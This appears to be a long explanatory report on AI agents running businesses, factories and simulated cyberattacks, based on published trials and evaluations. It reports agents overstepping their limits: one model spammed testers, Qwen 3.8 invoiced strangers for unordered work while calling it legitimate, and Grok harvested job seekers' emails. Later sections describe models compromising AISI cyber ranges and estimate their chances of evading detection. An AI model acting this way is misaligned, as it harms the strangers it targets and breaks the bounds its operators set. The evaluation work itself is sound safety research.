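GutCheck finished the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Its cash fell by $99.50, the price of the testers. Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline. The other $347.50 is presumably mostly the cost of running the model, which read 320.7 million tokens.

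Saul's most ordinary piece of marketing depended on a human. It asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, but a test for bots blocked Saul, so it asked him to post the message himself, and he agreed.

Daily News' *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, an unsigned summary, relays critics' argument that the instructions pushed Saul to pursue short-term growth and spend all its money before a strict deadline. The prompt does explain a lot of the bad behaviour. The goal was growth, not profit, so giving the app away was reasonable, and a day is too short for most honest marketing to work. Obstacles also contributed, and some were Bottleneck Labs' fault. Saul could not use one of its payment cards because of a broken service that the group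 had not tested properly. But the instructions did not call for paid customers. Saul chose that approach after the legitimate routes had closed, when a decent human marketer with the same instructions would have reported the problem.

### Seven models and fifteen start-ups

Bottleneck Labs then repeated the trial with more models and more time, which helps to distinguish the effects of the prompt from those of the model. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got a computer, a bank account with $300 and 72 hours. They were told to make as much money as they could, "starting now", and had to invent their own businesses.

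Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the worst offender. It offered paid checks of people's software and emailed so many people that its email provider cut it off. It then sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because the payment company Stripe would email the invoices for it. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". xAI's Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers, repeatedly advertised a CV service to them, and sent $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when recipients complained, and cancelled the invoices.

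Other agents given the same prompt did far less. Muse 1.2, from Meta, ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), and later paused for more than 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had spammed GutCheck's testers, sent 20 sales messages this time and spent $58 on advertising. It got one $19 order, which the customer never paid for. A demanding prompt therefore doesn't lead every model to send spam, or the same model to send it every time, but one run per model is too few to rank them by honesty.

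None of the seven businesses earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their capital, and running the models cost another $2,833. Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors across all seven, so the quality of the services had little effect on revenue.

Andon Labs ran a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with newer models and stricter rules. Agents started 15 online businesses on 30 November 2026. Three models each ran five of them for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to make refunds easy and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The averages below are calculated from Andon Labs' figures for each business.

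| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, and Astra came first because it spent the least, only $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2 was the only model to find more than one buyer. Its businesses included a Christmas service called Santa Picked Up, which made four sales, and a printer of funeral programmes, which made two.

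This trial comes closer than any other to a business run entirely by agents, because the agents chose the ideas and no human stepped in when they got into trouble. Petersson's claim that agents already run real businesses without a human decision-maker is true of these 15 if running a business doesn't require making a profit. Three days is a harsh test, though. Most human founders would have made no profit in that time either, and Andon Labs didn't give any humans the same $1,000 for comparison. A trial of several months would be much more informative, because the agents would have time to learn from their first customers and drop the ideas that had failed.

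### One-person companies

Some founders say they already have the company Altman predicted. Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* gives the account of one of them, who runs Polsia. Agents on the platform do the marketing, operations and customer support for other people's companies. Polsia opened on 15 December 2025, and less than three months later its founder reported revenue of nearly $500,000 a month and no employees.

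The revenue figure comes from the founder. If it is right, it is impressive for one person, but it doesn't show what was left after paying for the models, the servers and any advertising. A company with no employees may still use contractors or partner firms. Despite the headline, Polsia has a human chief executive, who had led teams before and first built the product as a tool for running earlier companies.

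Polsia's customers supply the idea and the direction for their companies, so they make the decisions BCG reserved for human founders. More importantly, Polsia's revenue is not the revenue of the companies its agents run. Customers may pay because the platform works or because they hope it will, and after three months many would not yet know whether it does. To support the claim that agents can run companies, the founder would have to publish what the customers' companies earn and how many are still open.

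*Build with Gemini XPRIZE*, Spero's contest entry, describes 13 agents that handle payroll, taxes and app releases for his business in Los Angeles. They found a $960 overpayment caused by staff entering the end of their shifts a day late. They also rebuilt the firm's 2025 tax return from its raw accounts, matching 576 of the 583 lines in the filed version, and found an $800 state tax payment that the firm had made twice. These are Spero's own figures, but a filed return is a better baseline than most trials of agents have. If the figures are accurate, agents can already do a good part of a small firm's bookkeeping, the kind of work at which TheAgentCompany's agents were weakest. Spero still sends every message and moves all the money himself. The agents have a connection to the bank, but he has withheld the credentials needed to make a payment.

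## Running a factory

Some factories already run for weeks with almost nobody inside, and engineers were building them long before AI agents existed. People call these plants "autonomous", but they also use the word for a new kind of plant, where an AI agent decides what to make, what to buy and how to set the machines. The fact that a factory can run with almost nobody inside is not evidence that an agent could make those decisions.

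### Lights-out factories

In a strictly "lights-out" plant, people never touch the product, according to Assembly Magazine. Few plants go that far. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, runs a well-known example. Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. The machine tools cut precision parts, and their control software monitors tool wear and keeps the process stable.

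People still program the system, do preventive maintenance and supervise the robots. Engineers also monitor the lines remotely and step in when necessary, according to *Lights-out manufacturing in 2026*, a blog post by the robot seller Standard Bots. The 30 days may therefore include some remote human intervention.

Engineers make most of the decisions before a factory starts running unattended. IMTS, an American manufacturing trade show, lists what they have to prepare, including the routines for measuring parts, the robots and grippers, the remote monitoring and the maintenance of tools. Planning in advance suits plants that make large numbers of nearly identical things. Even a fully unattended plant needs rules for handling exceptions, according to the consultancy EY. FANUC's factory is good evidence that machines can follow a plan for a month, but it provides little evidence about whether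 an AI agent could draw up the plan or change it when there is a problem with a supplier.

### No published trial in a real plant

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 field trial in which a language-model agent controlled scheduling, purchasing or process settings in a working plant, though a manufacturer may have run one privately. Korth et al. (2026), in a production-engineering journal, say that language models still have limited ability to act as autonomous agents in manufacturing.

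Some companies sell less ambitious systems. MakinaRocks' *Implementing a SDF with multi-agent systems* describes agents that turn plant staff's plain-language requests into operating commands. In the company's account, a person still decides what to request.

Researchers have also tested language models on single decisions. In *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (2025), a language model assigned mobile robots to machines. Output was higher than with simple rules such as "first come, first served" and about the same as with a system trained specifically for the job.

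A large model can take several seconds to answer, but a fast production line may need a decision within milliseconds. One solution is for the model to write scheduling rules that ordinary software applies. A plant run this way would be a lot like FANUC's, with an AI doing some of the engineers' work.

Agents have more time to think when planning maintenance. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested agents on predicting machine health, and the strongest averaged 32 minutes and about 2.8 million tokens per run. The four most capable models were too large for a plant's own hardware, so a factory using them would depend on an outside connection.

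### Production lines in a video game

The closest test of designing a factory is the video game Factorio, in which players mine ore, smelt it and link machines with conveyor belts to make increasingly complicated products. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) adapts the game for language models. The model writes short Python programs that place machines or move materials, then reads the results and error messages as text.

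The environment has two modes. In lab-play, the model receives all the parts it needs and must build a production line for one product. The 24 tasks range from an iron mine with two machines to a line with almost 100. For solid goods, the line must produce 16 items during a one-minute check. In open-play, the model starts on a new map and is told to build the largest factory it can in 5,000 steps. Its score is the value of everything it produces.

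Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in both modes at publication, but it completed only seven of the 24 lab tasks, with an average success rate of 21.9%. It led in open-play partly because it invested in research. After about 3,000 steps it unlocked better drills, which helped raise its score by half. Google's Gemini 2 Flash, by contrast, once spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand.

The models were poor at finding faults. When a line produced too little, they often checked whether each machine was working, but not whether the machines were connected correctly. They sometimes broke a section that had been running well. GPT-4o made the same invalid request 78 times in a row and received the same error message each time.

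The most recent formal results found are for models available in September 2025. The Factorio Learning Environment website reports that models solved some tasks in the harder half for the first time. Many did so by carrying materials between machines themselves and stockpiling them in chests, which could keep a production line running through the one-minute check even without a lasting supply. The developers still considered the models "shockingly bad" by human standards. There is no formal human baseline, though Hopkins and colleagues say they themselves outperformed the agents in the same amount of game time.

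These scores probably understate what current models can do. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* described a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished the game without human input. They wrote 2,783 programs and kept 42 reusable functions running between them, whereas the Factorio agents of 2025 rarely wrote reusable functions. But *Claude Plays Factorio*, a hobbyist's post from April 2026, describes a nearly complete iron-plate line that could not make plates because its furnaces had no coal. That is one person's experience on a cheap subscription.

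### The beer game

A plant manager also has to decide how much to make. Business schools have taught this since the 1960s with the beer distribution game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, every player chooses how much to order from the next one up. Deliveries typically take two weeks. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Many people forget the beer already on its way and order it again. As a result, a small rise in demand can cause huge swings in orders at the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

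*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) put a language model in each of the four positions and ran each model 30 times for 25 simulated weeks under identical conditions. The human baseline came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams. The "variation" column gives the standard deviation of total cost as a share of the average.

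| Model | Average cost | Costliest run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Without any special training, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the student teams' and Qwen3 4B's was 77% below. Those percentages put the students' average between about $5,900 and $6,900, so Llama's average was lower too. But the costliest runs with Llama and GPT-5 mini were well above the students' average. Customer demand was the same in every run, so the differences came from the models' decisions.

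The differences also grew along the chain. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip" and measure it by comparing how much two neighbouring players' orders in the same week vary from run to run:

amplification = variance of this player's orders ÷ variance of the orders from the player one step closer to the customer

Amplification above 1 means that decisions become less consistent closer to the factory. With Qwen3 4B, the retailer's orders barely varied while the factory's varied widely, and the spread grew over the weeks. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly four units every week.

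Asking the model 100 times and taking its most common answer did not fix this, which suggests the model lacked a stable rule for ordering. Two other remedies worked better. A fixed budget for each player reduced GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25% because it prevented panic buying. Training Qwen on simulated demand, with feedback pooled from all four positions, produced the results in the last row. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the extreme orders remained. In a real supply chain, the four positions often belong to different firms, which may not want to disclose their costs.

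These are the best results for agents in any management test so far, and they include a comparison with humans, but the game is narrow. Players choose a single number each week, no supplier goes bankrupt and no machine breaks down. The game is also a textbook classic, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it and its standard jump in demand from four units to eight.

The agents' results may vary no more between runs than results vary among people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents in the beer game were short-sighted and reproduced the human bullwhip effect, but made steadier decisions than people. A fair comparison of reliability would need the spread of the students' costs as well as their average.

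### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could direct a machine in a real building. Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and asked each model to fetch butter for someone in an office. It split the job into five smaller tasks and also tested the complete delivery. The model chose high-level actions, such as driving to a point on a map, and the robot's software handled the steering. The robot had no arms, so the test measured judgment and navigation rather than dexterity.

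The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs. Three people who controlled the robot through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building, averaged 95%. Each model attempted each task only five times, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be due to chance.

No model detected that the person expecting the butter had moved from the place marked on the map. Most drove the robot away before anyone confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 sent its robot back to the charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. A version of Gemini trained for robots scored only 27%.

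Newer models are much better at some of this. Import AI describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot, which Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate in August 2025. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 worked alone and completed every task but one in under ten minutes. In the earlier test, people assisted by a model had needed 181 minutes for the whole set. Opus 4.7 failed the remaining task, which involved repositioning a ball.

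Precise handling is a weakness elsewhere too. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated robot benchmark of 42 tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It excelled at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise ones, where specialised robot models did better. With a few more precision tasks in the benchmark, it might not have ranked first. Assembly-line work involves precise tasks, such as putting a tube into a rack, more often than number puzzles.

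### Why a factory is harder than a shop

A bad decision in a factory can destroy a machine or injure someone. When Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove, the café lost only the price of the eggs. During the butter tests, one model recognised a possible staircase, moved closer to take a warning photograph and drove the robot off the edge. The Minecraft agents died 605 times before they won, and learned from some of those deaths, but a factory can't let an agent learn through repeated failures that could wreck equipment or hurt people.

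Safety law limits what an owner may delegate. In the United States, for instance, workers generally have to cut off and lock a machine's power before they service it, so that nobody can start it while they are inside. An agent with remote control of the machines would have to work within such rules, and the employer would still be responsible if it didn't. Engineers usually keep emergency stops and safe limits in separate, simple systems that the agent can't override. These systems can prevent an explosion, but they won't stop an agent from making 10,000 parts in the wrong size.

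Sensors in a real factory can also mislead an agent. A thermometer can drift or come loose, and an agent that trusts it may keep correcting a process that was fine. Factorio's readings are accurate, yet almost 98% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in it came from mistaken assumptions about the state of the game. Hardware can also fail in ways nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots describes older robots from Agility Robotics that occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

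Stoppages change the economics as well. Suppose that an agent saves a plant $2,000 a day through better scheduling, and that a stoppage costs $500,000. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any plant:

break-even rate = saving per day ÷ cost of a stoppage = 2,000 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 250

If the agent causes more than one extra stoppage every 250 days, the plant would be better off without it, even if it does well on an average day. If each day carries the same independent risk, the plant would need about 750 days without an extra stoppage to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 250. None of the tests above comes close to that length. The beer game's 30 runs could show that agents reduce costs on average, but they could easily have missed a failure that happens once in 250 runs.

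## Simulated attacks on corporate networks

Attacking a computer network suits an AI agent better than running a shop or a factory because all the work is done on a computer and a mistake does the attacker little harm if nobody is watching. Most of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had taken over AISI's simulated company network from start to finish for the first time. By December two newer models had compromised a much better protected network in every run they completed. Neither network had a security team defending it.

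### From puzzles to a whole network

Researchers first tested models on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Failing one challenge doesn't affect the others. Models have become very good at them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

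AISI had by then begun to build harder tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they gave little evidence of how an attacker copes with a monitored network.

In a cyber range, the agent gets a foothold, a set of tools and a goal, such as reaching a protected database. It has to enter the first machines and spread from them to others until it reaches that goal. Each step depends on what the agent gained in the previous one, so an agent that can't get past the tenth step never attempts the eleventh, even if the eleventh is easy. The agent also has to remember what it has found and where, so ranges test long-term coherence, as the vending simulations do.

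GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did better on AISI's separate tasks than on a long chain of steps. Six of the separate tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. But it finished a 20-hour chain of steps in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found a similar but smaller gap in a model that anyone can download, which performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on separate tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

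### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from an internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring that groups these steps into nine milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got. The scaffold was a simple loop with standard security tools, plus software that condensed the agent's history when it grew too long.

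| Model | Reported | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

Three of the ten Mythos Preview runs completed the attack, reaching step 32. Given the model's overall average, the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average, not much further than its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

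AISI chose the target, told the model to attack it and gave it access to the network, but nobody approved or corrected the model's steps once a run had started. By that measure, these runs were more autonomous than anything in Anthropic's office shop, where a person checked every purchase.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so the result doesn't show how well it handles industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

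AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on the ranges, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A failed run therefore reflects the token limit as well as the model's ability, and a determined attacker could pay for more tokens. When AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on a harder range, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230.

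### What three successes in ten can show

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. The two ends come from asking which true rates would make the result surprising:

P(3 or more successes in 10, if the true rate is 6.7%) ≈ 2.5%

P(3 or fewer successes in 10, if the true rate is 65.2%) ≈ 2.5%

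The interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The increase from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

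A small gain in reliability at each step would also be enough to raise the share of completed runs from 30% to 60%. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. The same compounding makes it difficult to run a business for a year, and it means that the success rate on a long chain of steps can rise quickly after a long period in which no model finishes.

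Even the bottom of the interval is worrying if an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were 7%, five independent attempts would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. If it were 30%, the chance would be 83%. These figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which was true in the range. An intruder might therefore consider an agent excellent even if it failed seven times out of ten, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an agent running a business.

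### The trend in separate tasks

AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The direction and rough speed are fairly secure, because leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software results.

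The time horizons of the newest models are uncertain. The longest task in the set takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell at what length it would begin to fail. AISI got estimates only by limiting the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. To determine how long the tasks take, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

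A more basic problem is that the trend covers only separate tasks. AISI had only two ranges, too few to draw a trend for whole attacks, and GPT-5.5's results show that a model can master separate tasks long before it can reliably complete a whole attack.

### No defenders and no penalty for noise

A real company may have software that blocks suspicious programs and staff who investigate alarms. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

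Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos relays sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair objection to the more alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the range results were wrong. GPT-5.5 could be as capable as its score suggests and still do little damage if OpenAI's safeguards stop most misuse or if real defenders catch most intruders. It matters which explanation is right, because safeguards, unlike defenders, disappear when somebody releases a similar model for anyone to download.

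### Zero Energy

AISI addressed part of the problem with Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build and simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. Corporate, management and research systems are separate, and the computers run automated protection. Most importantly, the designers did not plant a route to the objective, as they had in earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by finding it.

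The models received the objective, which was administrative control of the research systems, and no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even with so few runs, the results are far more conclusive than those from April, as the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 74% for 12 out of 12 and at 72% for 11 out of 11. Both models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the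 range.

Engadget also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", which overstates what happened. A mistake in the range's configuration let the models reach internal systems from the start, without first getting through the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this position as "assumed compromise" and points out that breaking into an organisation is different from starting inside it. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also assumed that the attacker already had access. Entry from outside is therefore the least tested part of an attack in all three ranges, and a claim that an agent can run an attack end to end depends on it. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network.

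Other differences from a real network also made the task easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, which did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the most recent security updates. (The tests ran with the internet off, a sensible precaution given that agents under test have attacked real organisations.)

Some differences from real networks may have made the simulated one harder to attack. Real companies accumulate old, forgotten systems that an intruder can exploit, and Zero Energy had none. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of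 British company networks on their own. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Haigh was also concerned about how long safeguards will help. Developers can't monitor or cut off people who use freely downloadable models. AISI's work suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months, so he expects them to reach Astra's level during 2027.

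### Time to be noticed

Zero Energy's automated protection could block an action, but nobody was there to investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or reset a password. The long running times suggest how much this could matter. Suppose that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour of activity. The figure is invented, but it allows a comparison:

chance of staying unnoticed = 0.95^hours

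GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and would go unnoticed 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and would go unnoticed 45% of the time. The fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to start after staff go home and end before they return. It would go unnoticed 76% of the time.

The real odds would depend on what the agent did as well as how long it took. An agent that had to avoid detection would probably work more slowly, and one that noticed an alarm might change its approach. Still, the calculation shows why a faster model is more dangerous than a slower one on a defended network, even if both always succeed on an undefended one.

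Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a little direct evidence on stealth. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra's release. Astra's average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios was 59%, against Sol's 27%. On separate tasks that tested evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. On these tasks, at least, Astra was much better than Sol at carrying out attacks but no better at hiding them. If that holds more widely, the lack of a security team in AISI's tests is the most important limitation of its results.

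*Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release from Alias Robotics, claims that in the company's tests AI attackers succeeded every time against an undefended network and never against one with an active AI defender. The company sells the defensive system, and the release's list of findings gives neither the number of attempts nor the models that attacked. It is plausible that an AI defender helps, since even a simple defender can shut out an intruder it has noticed, but a fall from 100% to 0% needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

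### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, sets two cyber levels that require extra safeguards. OpenAI says the lower level, High, covers models that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits (attacks using software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed) against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* paraphrases the framework itself a little differently, as saying that a High model could help scale up cyber operations by automating them end to end, or could automate the discovery and use of significant flaws.

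A model that helps a skilled human intruder would qualify under OpenAI's explanation even if the human made every important decision, so qualifying would not show that the model can act on its own.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can, without human help, find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity.
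- It can devise and carry out new strategies for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

The second condition describes a fully autonomous cyber operation, in which a person supplies the goal and the model does everything else against a carefully protected target. The first condition is narrower, because a model could meet it by producing exploits for people to use, without attacking a network itself.

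OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

### The evidence behind the designation

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this score may be inflated, because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

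OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took control of a computer that opened a prepared file in the browser, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

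These results are strong evidence that Astra can develop serious exploits with little help. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. They also don't show that Astra can plan and run an attack on an organisation. The best evidence for that in September was Astra's 59% score on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, nine out of ten of which it solved at least once.

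Irregular also reported results from its FrontierCyber test, which uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. But neither model solved anything in the top group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's second condition requires attacks on "hardened" targets. Astra could meet that condition without contradicting Irregular's conclusion if "fully hardened" is a stricter standard, but neither company distinguishes the two terms in its published account, and whether Astra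 was Critical in September depends partly on that distinction.

OpenAI had some reason to avoid the label, which delayed the release and required the company to restrict Astra's strongest cyber functions. But it also benefits from a reputation for having the most capable model, so its incentives don't show whether the label was justified.

Outsiders could check only parts of the case. Irregular ran its tests with OpenAI and withheld the details of the flaws Astra found because some may still be in products people use. The makers of the affected software can confirm that the flaws exist, but not how much help Astra had in finding them. Independent researchers couldn't repeat the expert tests with the public model because it is trained to refuse such requests, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities.

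AISI's Zero Energy results came three months later and are the best independent check so far. They bear on the second condition because the models were given only a goal and found their own way through a hardened network. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report, says that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra versions as Critical. This is true for a network where the intruder starts inside and nobody responds.

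## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to break into real organisations. This was five months before AISI reported that a model had completed its simulated company network. Anthropic said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and security researchers began disputing its account within a day. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, so the figure is better evidence of how much labour the agent saved than of what it could have done alone.

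### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs, against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

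If a handful means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say whether the others failed because the agent couldn't get in, because defenders stopped it or because Anthropic banned the accounts first. But the campaign included breaking into networks from outside, which AISI's ranges have barely tested.

Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind Project Vend, gave Congress some of the reasons under oath in December. He said that the targets matched known Chinese interests and that the operators kept Chinese working hours, observing lunch breaks and national holidays, according to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country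 does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built their own. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham gave a simpler explanation in his testimony, that the American model was better. He also said that the group went to great lengths to hide, which would be strange if it wanted publicity. Anthropic has not published all its evidence, so outsiders can't settle who was behind the campaign.

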